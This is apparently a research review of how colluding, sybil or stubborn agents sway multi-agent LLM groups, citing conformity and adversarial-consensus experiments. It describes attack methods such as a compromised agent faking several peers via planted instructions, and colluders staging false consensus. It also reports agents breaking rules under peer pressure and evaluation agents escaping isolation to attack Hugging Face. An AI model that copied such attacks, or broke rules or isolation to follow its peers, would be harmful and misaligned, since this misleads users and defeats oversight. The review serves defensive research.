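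Dietrich and List prove that as a jury sharing the same evidence grows, its chance of reaching a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of trials and each juror has an 80% chance of reading it correctly. A single juror is right 74% of the time and a majority of nine is right 88% of the time, but no jury of any size can do better than 90%. Nine jurors who were each right 74% of the time on separate evidence would reach the right verdict 94% of the time, and adding more would bring that figure arbitrarily close to 100%.

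If a court needed to be 95% sure before convicting, no jury in the first example could justify a conviction, even a unanimous one. Similarly, if there is a 10% chance that the documentation page is out of date, a thousand reviewers that rely on it cannot make us more than 90% sure that the login change is safe.

### What the reports cannot reveal

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines redundant reports more exactly. Let Θ be the unknown answer, R the reports that an agent has already accepted, and Z a new report. The new report is an epistemic sybil if

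I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where I is conditional mutual information, which here measures how much Z would reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has R. The identity of the sender and the wording of the report play no part in the definition. An honest agent that summarises a colleague's finding may produce an epistemic sybil just as a fake reviewer does. The definition also depends on what came before, since a summary can inform someone who has not seen the original and add nothing for someone who has.

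Bara then proves that no method that uses only the reports can always handle such cases correctly. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, yes and no, and each report is right 70% of the time. Two reports say yes. An agent should be 70% confident in yes if the second report is a copy of the first, and about 84% confident if the two are independent. The reports are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only the reports must give the same confidence in both, which will be off by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

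An agent could choose a figure in between, based on how likely it thinks copying is, much as a conciliatory agent can allow for a chance of collusion. But it must base that estimate on something other than the two reports. Bara's proof also assumes that the agent knows how reliable each report is, which it may not in practice.

### Rereading one source

Several reports from one source can be worth more than a single report, because one reader may catch something that another misses. Bara shows how much repeated reading can add in a simple model where the answer is a number.

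The source gives a figure that differs from the truth by a random error with variance σ². Each agent that reads the source adds a reading error of its own, with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of *m* reports has an error variance of

σ² + ν²/*m*

Adding readers shrinks the second term but not the first, because they all inherit the source's error. But the average of reports from *m* separate sources has an error variance of (σ² + ν²)/*m*, which falls towards zero as *m* grows.

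Agents built on the same model may also make similar reading errors. If the correlation between their errors is γ, the average of many reports can't have an error variance below σ² + γν². Adding another copy of the model doesn't reduce the part of the error that all copies share.

For the reviewers of the login change, σ² may be small and γ large. The code largely settles whether the program accepts expired tokens, so sharing it does not mislead them as sharing an outdated page would. But they can still misread it in the same way. Another copy of the same model would therefore add little. Running a test would add more, because a test goes wrong in different ways than the model does.

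### Bara's experiments

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of companies invented for the test, so it could not have learned about them in training. Each memo gave one figure directly and two others as percentages, and the model had to combine them into a total. The true revenue differed from the memo's total by a random amount, so even a careful reader would be somewhat wrong.

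Bara then combined the reports in several ways and computed a 95% interval for each company, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The naive method treated every report as independent. Its intervals contained the true figure 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo, because the additional reports made the intervals much narrower while hardly improving the estimates.

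A second method took into account which reports came from the same memo. Its intervals contained the true figure between 85% and 94% of the time, however many reports there were. It fell short because the model's reading errors were strongly correlated, with γ at about 0.72. When Bara also allowed for this correlation, the intervals contained the true figure between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time. Bara tested this last method after seeing the second one fall short, and calls the result exploratory, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies.

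The table uses Bara's measured error sizes to calculate how many reports on separate memos would be as informative as a given number of reports on one memo. The calculation assumes that readers of separate memos make independent errors.

| Reports on one memo | Equivalent number of independent reports if reading errors are independent | Equivalent number with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
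| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 3.03 | 1.23 |

In another test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, the naive method's intervals contained the true figure 40% of the time. With 16 memos, they contained it 92.7% of the time, the same as the method that was given each report's source. Having many reports therefore did no harm as long as each had its own source.

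These figures come from one small model doing one kind of arithmetic. The correlation could be lower in a group that mixes models, or higher on questions that all the agents misunderstand in the same way. The general pattern is more reliable than the numbers because it follows from the mathematics as well as the data.

### Filtering out similar reports

An agent that does not know where reports come from could group those with similar wording and count each group once. Bara tested software that does this by comparing the explanations attached to the reports. Each set contained four reports, which came from either one memo or four. On average, the software found 1.425 more groups when the wording was dissimilar than when it was similar. It found 0.04 more groups when the reports came from four memos than when they came from one, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

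The difficult cases were similarly worded reports from different memos and differently worded reports from the same memo. However strict Bara made the software, it got about 85% or more of the pairs wrong in at least one of these two cases.

The design made a weak response to the source almost inevitable. To vary the wording separately from the evidence, Bara replaced each explanation with stock text that took nothing from the memo, so the software had no trace of the source to find. The experiment, which Bara describes as a deliberately artificial stress test, shows that an attacker who controls the wording can defeat this kind of filter. It provides little evidence about how well the filter would work on explanations that honest agents write themselves.

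An attacker could easily vary the wording. The three bad reviewers of the login change already gave three different explanations. But honest reviewers that independently ran the same kind of test might describe their results in almost the same words and lose credit for their separate work.

### Missing and forged records

Instead of guessing, a project can keep a provenance record, which lists the documents, tests and messages behind each report. A project that runs all its agents on its own machines can log every file they open and every test they run. It can then see that eight approvals depend on one page without relying on the reviewers' own accounts. But Bara notes that two documents may both draw on a third that nobody recorded. A model may also use something it learned in training, which a log of opened files would not show.

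When agents supply their own records of their sources and independent evidence counts for more, an agent can gain influence by hiding that it used the same source as its colleagues. An honest agent may also have to withhold its sources, like a journalist who wants to show that two accounts come from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptographic methods might let an agent prove that its sources are distinct without revealing them, but leaves open both how to do this and how to reward agents for reporting their sources truthfully.

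The sources can also be fake. An attacker might publish the same false claim about token checks on five websites, and five reviewers that each consulted a different site would appear to have five evidence roots. To catch this, the project would have to find out who controls the websites, which is Douceur's problem applied to websites instead of agents. An authentic record can show that a reviewer read a page, but not that the page is true.

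An agent that receives reports without records of their sources could count them all as one. This protects it from a flood of fake reports but gives too little weight to independent ones. Four agreeing reports that are independent and each right 70% of the time would shift the odds by a factor of 2.3 instead of 30. Honest agents that cannot document their sources would lose most of their influence. Bara recommends methods from engineering, such as covariance intersection, which combines numerical estimates without overstating confidence, however closely their errors are related. Partial records can help such methods discard less information by ruling out some of the possible connections.

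### True but selected evidence

Colluders may not need to forge anything. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an attack from individually true statements. They used tweets about six news events that had given rise to false rumours, including the 2015 Germanwings plane crash. A team of attacking agents selected tweets labelled as true or as non-rumours, arranged the material so that readers would infer a false connection between the facts, and posted it in pieces from several fake accounts. Other language models, acting as neutral analysts, read the posts and reported their conclusions about what had happened.

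The analysts accepted the false conclusion 74.4% of the time on average across eight proprietary models and 70.6% across six models with public weights. Most of these models are now old. The newest proprietary one, Claude 4.5 Haiku, accepted it least often, at 42.4%, so the averages may overstate the danger for current models.

Hu and colleagues have mixed evidence for their claim that stronger reasoning makes models easier to mislead. Among the open models, those trained for reasoning accepted the false conclusion more often than ordinary models of similar size. But GPT-4.1 accepted it less often than its two smaller versions did.

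They also tested whether a second stage of checking would help. For each false claim, five analysts read the posts, and then either a majority vote or a judge model decided whether to accept their conclusion. The judge, which could see the original posts as well as the analysts' reports, did slightly better than the vote, but both accepted the false claim more than half the time. The analysts were honest and worked separately, but they had all read the same misleading selection of posts, so their agreement added little evidence, as it would for Dietrich and List's jurors.

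Checking who owned the accounts might have revealed that one party was behind the posts, though Hu and colleagues did not test this. Counting evidence roots might instead have made an agent more confident in the posts, because each one could trace back to a separate, genuine observation.

Counting agents can overstate the evidence when an attacker chooses which results they report. Suppose the project has 100 tests. All of them pass if the login change is sound, and 20 fail if it is flawed. If someone runs ten tests at random and all pass, the odds that the change is sound rise by a factor of about 10.5, because a flawed change would pass ten random tests less than 10% of the time. But an attacker that chooses the tests can find ten that pass whether or not the change is flawed. Its ten true results should leave the odds unchanged, even if ten agents with ten different owners each report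 one.

An agent therefore needs to know who selected the evidence and what they left out. In a software project, reviewers can often do this easily by running all 100 tests themselves or picking some at random. Analysts of a breaking news story have no complete list of the evidence. For them, Hu and colleagues suggest tracing each step from the evidence to the conclusion and flagging any causal link that no single piece of evidence supports. A reviewer could apply the same check to the attacker's ten results. These show only that ten particular cases work, so the reviewer could ask whether any of them involved an expired token.

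## How far apparent agreement moves current models

A staged majority helps an attacker only if agents respond to how many peers are on each side. A language model that joins a group without instructions about disagreement may be conciliatory, steadfast or something in between, and researchers have tried to measure which. Most experiments so far change both the number of peers on each side and the reasons those peers give, so they can't separate the two effects.

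### One agent and five advisers

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas et al., 2024) showed that one adversary could mislead the other language models in a debate, and that its persuasiveness affected its success. Later researchers varied the number of adversaries.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied a lead agent that consults five peers and then decides alone. Each peer sent an answer and a rationale, which the lead agent read in random order. The researchers secretly told some of the peers, from none to all five, to argue for a wrong answer, while the rest tried to solve the problem. All six agents in each test ran on the same model, and the models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma3 12B. The questions covered social bias, academic subjects and the choice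 of software tools.

With five honest peers, the lead agent generally did as well as it did alone, or slightly better. Most models withstood one or two adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed once three of the five peers argued for the wrong answer. When all five did, Gemma3 12B got fewer than 10% of the questions right. The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, fell steadily from the first adversary onwards. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, was similarly susceptible in the lead role.

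An agent that counted votes would also fail at about three adversaries, because three outnumber the two remaining honest peers, or tie with them if the lead agent counts its own reading. But each adversary also adds a false argument and replaces a peer that might have offered a sound one, so the lead agent gets worse arguments as well as a worse vote count. Ko and colleagues had also instructed it to integrate its peers' opinions, which may have made it more conciliatory.

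The study also varied what the adversaries wrote while keeping their number fixed. A lead agent running Qwen2.5 7B did worse when its three adversaries ran the larger Qwen2.5 14B. A single adversary did more damage with three paragraphs than with one sentence. The longer text lowered the smaller Qwen model's score on the bias questions by 3 to 4 percentage points. It lowered the larger model's score by about 10 points on the bias questions that gave enough context to settle the answer. When three adversaries stressed their expertise or argued in formal logical steps, the larger model made more mistakes on academic questions, but there was little additional effect on the smaller one.

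These models were therefore responding to more than the number of agents that agreed. It isn't clear that they were responding to good reasons, since all these arguments defended wrong answers and some were more effective only because they were longer. A lead agent reviewing the login change might resist a single short approval but give way to a long one.

### An AI doctor with colluding assistants

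*Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) reports larger effects in a medical setting. An "AI doctor" answers a patient's question after hearing from assistant agents that all recommend the same wrong treatment and refer vaguely to new protocols and safety concerns. The main test used Llama 3.3 70B, four assistants and 50 questions about common medicines.

The experiment used three kinds of doctor. The first was scripted to accept any recommendation shared by more than three assistants, and it gave harmful advice every time. The second, a model instructed to respect the majority, gave harmful advice in 98% of cases. The third had no instruction about the majority and gave harmful advice at the same rate.

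The first result follows from the script. The second shows little more than a model obeying its prompt, although a real hospital system could plausibly use such a prompt. In one example from the paper, the doctor acknowledges that guidelines recommend one drug, then takes its consultants' repeated agreement as a sign that practice has changed.

The third result would matter most, because nobody told that doctor to conform. But Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the reference answer as harmful, including a different dose of the right drug, and they say that this doctor often named the right drug but got the dose wrong. They report no run without adversaries, so some or all of these errors might have occurred anyway. In a smaller exploratory test with only two colluding assistants, the doctor told to respect the majority answered correctly, while the one without that instruction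 still failed. If pressure from the assistants were the main cause of the errors, the doctor told to respect the majority should have been more likely to fail.

Bashir and colleagues then added a verifier, a separate agent that checks the final prescription against trusted guidelines and can overrule the doctor. Harmful advice fell from 98% to zero. But the verifier used the same reference answers that the researchers used for marking, so it was very unlikely to fail. The result shows that a checker with the right answer can ignore any number of colluders, but not how well a verifier would do if it had to find the relevant guideline itself and apply it to a patient with several illnesses. Software projects sometimes avoid this problem because a test can provide the answer directly, for example by trying to log in with an expired token.

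### One agent posing as several

In both of those studies the attacker controlled every agent that took its side. *MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025) tested whether one compromised agent can look like a larger group. The attacker plants instructions in outside material that the agent reads. The agent then writes a single message that looks like answers from several agents, all agreeing on the same mistake. This is a sybil attack that needs no new accounts, because the extra identities exist only in the text.

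Four agents debated for three rounds, with one of them compromised and imitating two others. The group's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on questions about logical fallacies. A group of four identical Qwen1.5 agents lost less on logical fallacies, dropping from 94% to 78%. The attack also lengthened the debates, and on the two easier arithmetic sets of the four, the agents produced more than three times as much text as usual.

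The larger drops were probably measured on sets of only about 15 questions, since most of the reported percentages are exact multiples of one fifteenth. The attack also took over the group's strongest member, an agent running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without an attack, a group that ran only the weaker model averaged about 60% on the arithmetic problems, compared with 93% for the mixed group, so some of the drop may come from losing the stronger model's help.

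The experiment can't show how much the fake identities contributed, because Cui and Du did not test the same agent giving the same wrong answer under its own name only. By their count, one compromised agent and two imaginary ones only tie with three honest agents. The message also claimed high confidence and described the imaginary agents as widely recognised and powerful. When the researchers enlarged the group to six agents with one still compromised, the attack remained about as effective. They attribute this to the text endorsing the false answers, so the effect seems to come more from false authority than from a false majority.

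Among the honest agents that read the message, reasoning models tended to trust their own first answer when peers contradicted it, while conventional models were more likely to follow the peers.

### Independent and colluding attackers

If agents responded only to the number of opponents, attackers would gain nothing by coordinating. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attackers with colluding ones. Five agents, two of them attackers, worked on a task for up to three rounds. In the independent attacks, each attacker acted alone, either stating false facts with confidence or behaving disruptively. In the colluding attacks, the two endorsed each other's claims and questioned anyone who disagreed (false consensus), discredited one chosen agent (targeted suppression), or rejected everything that outsiders said (group exclusion).

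The researchers used 100 questions from each of five test sets, covering arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The table gives the average percentage of questions on which the attackers misled the group.

| Model | Independent: false facts | Independent: disruption | Colluding: false consensus | Colluding: targeted suppression | Colluding: group exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
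| Qwen3-32B | 32.4 | 32.8 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4 | 26.8 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 54.4 |

False consensus beat the better of the two independent attacks by 15 points for DeepSeek, 19 for the smaller Qwen model and 6 for the larger one. With DeepSeek, the advantage was 25 points on programming tasks but only 2 on general knowledge. With the larger Qwen model, the independent attackers did better than the false consensus on one set of arithmetic problems, 53% to 46%.

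The number of attackers stayed at two, so something else caused the difference. Two independent attackers may have split their influence by pushing different wrong answers, or mutual endorsement may have made a claim look confirmed. The colluders also attacked dissenters, which might have made honest agents doubt each other. Tao and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. Two attackers among five is also more than the one third that classical quorum rules allow, so the results do not test those rules within their limits.

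The three attackers in the review of the login change resemble the false-consensus group, except that they take care to give different explanations. The attackers in Tao and colleagues' study endorsed each other openly, and the study's defence looks for this pattern of mutual support. It would have less evidence to detect if the colluders never mentioned each other.

### Answers that change without any peers

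All these studies measure wrong answers after an attack, but some of those answers may not come from agents giving in to their peers, because language models also change their answers for no visible reason. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these unexplained changes happen.

In one experiment with no attackers, five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The experiment used 1,040 questions on which the five disagreed, giving 5,200 pairs of one agent and one question. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its own first answer: it reconsidered without seeing the other agents' answers, saw their answers, or saw both their answers and their reasoning.

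| What the agent saw before answering again | Answers that changed | Accuracy of individual agents on the disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First answer) | – | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Nothing from its peers | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the answers changed with no peer involved. Seeing the peers' answers added about 10 percentage points, and also seeing their reasons added fewer than 4. An experiment with only this last condition would have suggested that debate changed about half of the answers.

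Of the 3,277 pairs that stayed the same on reconsideration, 960, or 29.3%, switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw the peers' answers without any reasons. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity, and it is the best evidence here that peers' answers alone move a model. The figure probably includes some chance changes. On a second set of questions, three identical calls to the model, with no peer information, disagreed in 22.4% of comparisons, so an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it if asked again. The wording of the request also mattered. On that second set, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

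Conformity corrected more answers than it made wrong. Of the 960 switches, 349 replaced a wrong answer with the right one, 295 did the reverse, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. A conciliationist would expect something like this from honest peers. But about half of the agents that had wrong answers and had kept them on reconsideration had no peer with the right answer to copy.

Another 487 agents kept their answers when shown only the other agents' positions, but switched after reading their reasoning. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong. The reasoning came from copies of the same model, which may find their shared mistakes convincing. The majority answer was right just as often after each agent reconsidered alone as after a full debate, which used 57% more text.

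Hao and colleagues also wrote the peers' answers themselves to control how many of the four were correct. When none was, the agents got 5.6% of the questions right. The figure rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The largest jump came when the number of correct peers matched the number of wrong ones, much as Ko and colleagues' lead agents failed when wrong peers outnumbered correct ones. An attacker able to add or remove one vote would have the most influence near that point.

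### Positions, assertions and arguments

Another experiment by Hao and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of a peer's position from the effect of its reasons. A single peer always gave a wrong answer, and only what accompanied that answer changed. In the first version, the peer just stated the answer. In the second, it added that the answer was correct. In the third, it added general remarks that looked like reasoning but did not help solve the problem. In the fourth, it gave a plausible but false argument about that particular question. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

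| What the peer sent with its wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General remarks that solve nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A specific false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Compared with a bare claim, empty reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer, made DeepSeek less likely to do so, and made little difference to Qwen. A specific false argument was the most effective message for all three. DeepSeek behaved more like a steadfast agent than GPT-4o did, since it mostly ignored positions and discounted empty reasoning, but a specific false argument still moved it in more than a third of cases. This counts against relying on steadfastness alone as a defence.

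The columns do not rank the models fairly, because Hao and colleagues chose the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of being misled. The researchers also assigned the agents a correct starting answer, which GPT-4o itself had given in only 253 of the 500 cases. An agent may abandon an assigned answer more easily than one it worked out. The specific arguments were longer than the general remarks, and Ko and colleagues' results suggest that length itself has an effect.

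### Agreement that somebody merely claims

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that other, named models had already agreed on an answer that was in fact wrong. These "auditors", as the paper calls them, exist only in the prompt and never say anything. In 22,500 runs, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with zero to five auditors, in settings based on three well-known benchmarks.

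The alphasignalai newsletter article *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One* describes the task in the paper's first version, from May 2026. The model has to find an identification code by linking three facts, which the prompt supplies among irrelevant log entries. The prompt also includes a wrong code, labelled as a peer's guess. With two or more auditors, the prompt adds that they all agree on the wrong code and will review the model's output. The model therefore has the information to check the claim, and the prompt gives no reasons for the auditors' agreement.

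Adding two auditors cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.43 in the setting based on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.23 in the setting based on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, and from 0.98 to 0.09 in the one based on Multi-Challenge. Gemini's accuracy fell as low as 0.59. Shehata and Li report that Claude never gave way, in any setting or with any number of auditors. But in the first version of the paper, as alphasignalai points out, Claude got only about half the answers right in the Multi-Challenge setting even with no auditors. Its resistance to the auditors therefore did not make its answers reliable.

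In the first setting, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 when the prompt listed two auditors in one order and 0.61 when it listed them in the other. The order should not affect either a conciliatory or a steadfast agent. Groups of auditors from the model's own family also did more harm than mixed groups. A careful reasoner would give less weight to agreement within its own family, since agreement from its own copies adds the least evidence.

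Shehata and Li summarise the effect in an equation. If S₀ is the model's accuracy without auditors, its accuracy under pressure is

S = S₀ × e^(−(H/γ) × L)

where H is the difficulty of the task, γ is the model's resistance and L is the total pressure. L is a sum over the auditors, and each one's contribution depends on its position in the list, its authority and whether it belongs to the model's family. The researchers do not claim that the data require this particular form. Because every auditor adds to L, the equation implies that adding one always lowers accuracy. In the May version, however, GPT-5.4's score in the SWE-bench setting rose from 0.23 with two auditors to 0.37 with five, as alphasignalai notes. Unanimity among five might seem less believable than among two, as it would to the suspicious conciliationist described earlier, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

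### Stated answers and held answers

An agent's stated answer is the one it reports to the group, and its held answer is the one its own reasoning supports. The two can differ if the agent works out the right result but reports the answer its peers favor. This matters when choosing a remedy, because a secret ballot might recover the held answer if pressure changes only the stated one, but a ballot taken after the discussion would be too late if pressure changes the reasoning itself.

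Shehata and Li looked for such a gap by comparing GPT-5.4's written reasoning with its final answers. In the SWE-bench setting with two auditors, they rated the validity of the reasoning at 0.68 on average, but only 23% of the final answers were correct. They conclude that the model often derived the right code and then deliberately reported the wrong one to satisfy the group.

The measurement supports a weaker conclusion. In the first version of the paper, another language model rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 according to whether it cited the three facts, and the researchers divided the rating by five. A validity of 0.68 is therefore an average rating of 3.4, not the share of problems the model solved. The lowest possible score is 0.2, even for reasoning that used none of the facts. Reasoning could also cite all three facts and still draw the wrong conclusion. A model's written reasoning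 may not reflect the process that produced its answer, so a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer does not establish intent.

A model can lose accuracy without joining the majority. In the first version, alphasignalai reports, a single auditor from the Claude family reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy in the Multi-Challenge setting from 0.98 to 0.10. The model disregarded the task in 85% of those runs and adopted the wrong code in only 7%. With two auditors in the SWE-bench setting, it reported the wrong code 74% of the time. A group that recorded only whether each answer was right would miss this difference, which matters because disregarding the task blocks a decision, while reporting the wrong code helps an attacker control it.

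In the review of the login change, a project could compare each reviewer's notes with its vote and query any reviewer that describes the flaw but votes to approve the change. This would catch the mismatch that Shehata and Li describe, whatever its cause. It would miss a reviewer that read the approvals first and wrote its notes to fit them.

### From answers to conduct

Agents can also copy their peers. Check Point, a security vendor, tested whether scripted teammates could get an agent to break a rule. Arguments for breaking the rule lowered the rate of violations, but seeing teammates change their minds raised it from 44% to 98%. This may be because an argument for misconduct resembles the requests that developers train models to refuse, while a teammate's change of mind gives the agent nothing specific to reject. Check Point has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks work.

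The result conflicts with Hao and colleagues' experiment, in which adding an argument made a wrong answer more persuasive. An agent taking a multiple-choice quiz has no standing reason to distrust an argument for one of the options, whereas an agent with a rule to follow has reason to distrust arguments against the rule, and may recall this when someone openly makes one. An instruction to consider only reasons might therefore protect an agent's conduct more than it protects the accuracy of its answers.

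Agents can produce this kind of agreement among themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 700 of some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated joined the attack after communicating on an unsanctioned message board. One agent cited its peers' behaviour, but no outside attacker had staged their agreement.

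### Scripted peers and short tasks

The peers in most of these experiments could not hold a real discussion. In Ko and colleagues' study, each peer sent only one message, so honest peers could not rebut false arguments, the lead agent could not ask for clarification, and an adversary could not adapt to objections. Live discussion might therefore make a staged majority more or less persuasive. Ko and colleagues also point out that their single-round design leaves out memory and trust, which an attacker could build up over many tasks.

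The tasks were short, and most had one answer that the researchers already knew. This makes mistakes easy to count but prevents much of what a careful agent would do when others disagree with it. A reviewer that doubts its reading of the login code can run the program, while an agent answering a multiple-choice question can usually only reconsider, which by itself changed more than a third of GPT-4o's answers. Shehata and Li's software setting has the same limitation, because the model had to link three facts in a prompt rather than repair code.

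Models differ too much to give a general rate of conformity. With two auditors, GPT-5.4 lost most of its accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost none on the same tasks. Even without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when asked the same questions again, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so a project would have to test the ones it runs, with the prompts it uses.

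Instructions that reduce harmful switches may also reduce helpful ones. Hao and colleagues tried to identify the agents most likely to copy a peer and prompted them to judge independently. Among those agents, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful switches by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

None of these experiments varies the number of independent sources behind a majority while keeping the majority the same size, so they can't show whether any model gives more weight to separate evidence than to repetition.

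## Whether a few stubborn agents can capture a group or only stop it agreeing

Most of those experiments surrounded a model with opponents. Many attackers will control only a few agents, and researchers have reached different conclusions about what a few agents that never change their answer can do. In some experiments the group fails to agree, while in others it adopts the minority's answer and keeps it after the minority has left. The averaging example, in which one stubborn agent slowly drew nine others to its answer, doesn't show which result to expect from language models, because they do not simply average the answers they receive.

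### Preventing agreement on a number

In Berdoz and colleagues' number game, agents often failed to agree even when all of them were honest. Of 600 such games, played in groups of four, eight and sixteen, 41.6% ended in a valid agreement, meaning one on a number that an agent had started with. Groups running Qwen3-14B managed this in 67.4% of games, and groups running the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse, with the rate falling from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen.

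Warning the agents about attackers also made agreement less frequent and slower, even when no attackers were present. In games without malicious agents, Qwen3-14B groups reached valid agreement 59.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned that malicious agents might be present, compared with 75.4% without the warning. The warned groups also took about twice as long.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, running 25 games for each number of attackers. Even one attacker made valid agreement much rarer. The honest agents seldom settled on an invalid number. Instead, in most of the failed games, they had still not agreed when the fifty rounds ran out.

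The eight honest agents had enough votes to end every game without the attackers' help, since a two-thirds vote takes six votes in a group of nine and eight in a group of twelve. The attackers could therefore keep a game going only by influencing the honest agents, either by keeping their numbers apart or by giving them a reason to go on waiting.

The honest agents' instructions may have made waiting more likely. One line of the prompt said that all agents had to propose the same value to win, while another required this only of the honest agents. An agent that followed the first line would have kept playing for as long as one attacker proposed a different value. The same could happen in code review. If a project needs seven votes out of ten but tells its reviewers to aim for unanimity, they may let a lone saboteur with no formal veto block a decision.

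Wrong agreements were rare, but this is only weak evidence that groups resist capture, because the attackers were not attempting it. Berdoz and colleagues told them to prevent agreement, gave them no number to promote, and counted a timeout as a win for them. The samples were also small, and an outcome that never occurs in 25 games could still have a true rate as high as about 13%.

### Scattering a large population

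Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied stubborn agents that did have a position to promote. He first measured how eight small open models revise their confidence in a claim after hearing from one peer, using about 73,000 short exchanges. He then built an updating rule for each model from these measurements and used the rules to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. In each of 30 rounds, every agent heard from one randomly chosen neighbour. Up to 10% of the agents were stubborn and always rated the claim 95% likely to be true.

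A run counted as reaching consensus if the standard deviation of the agents' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, ended below 0.12. The table shows how often this happened for the six models for which Dhayalkar reports the comparison.

| Model | Runs reaching consensus with no stubborn agents | Runs reaching consensus with 10% stubborn agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 100% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
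| Gemma-2 9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |

The stubborn agents persuaded few others. They moved the population's average confidence by at most 0.15, and by only about 0.03 for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-3 4B. The Qwen2.5 3B agents ended up spread over a wider range of views, not split into two opposing camps.

One reason may be that language models sometimes react against a peer. When agent and peer clearly disagreed, the models moved away from the peer's view in 5% to 24% of exchanges, though some of this may be drift that would have happened anyway. Uneven exposure to stubborn agents may also have contributed. Over 30 rounds, an agent would hear from a stubborn neighbour about three times on average, but some would hear from one more often and others not at all.

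If the measured spread includes the stubborn agents, their fixed values may account for part of the drop. If the other 90% all settled on a confidence of 0.5 and the stubborn 10% stayed at 0.95, the standard deviation would be 0.135. The run would then count as a failure even though every agent that could change its mind agreed.

### A flip that outlasts the attackers

Stubborn agents captured groups in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026). Fifty agents running the same model each held one of two opinions. At every step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions, and asked it to choose one opinion to support. The agent saw no arguments and had no memory, even of its own previous opinion.

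In one test with Gemma 3 27B, the two opinions were "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided consistently settled on the first. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents supporting the second, the 50 ordinary agents switched to it and stayed with it after the 35 were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to renewable energy even after 225 stubborn agents had been added and removed.

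Thirty-five of 85 agents is 41%, a large minority, but De Marzo and colleagues write that fewer than 10% can be enough in some cases.

They explain the difference between the two questions with an equation. Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, from −1 if everyone supports the second to 1 if everyone supports the first. An agent picks the first opinion with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*)))

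where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model conforms, and *h* measures how strongly it prefers the first opinion. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, for example, an agent that sees an even split picks its preferred opinion 60% of the time. If all the others support the opposite opinion, it picks its preferred one less than 3% of the time.

Physicists use the same mathematics, called the Curie-Weiss model, to describe magnets. Each atom tends to point the same way as the others, while an outside magnetic field pulls them all in one direction. If the atoms align with each other strongly enough, the metal stays magnetised after the field is removed, and a weak field in the opposite direction will not reverse it. Similarly, agents that conform to each other can keep an opinion that goes against their own preference.

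A group stays flipped under two conditions. The first is that β is greater than 1. When the lead is small, agents lean towards the leading side by about β times that lead, so a small lead grows only if β exceeds 1. The second is that the agents' own preference is weak enough:

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β

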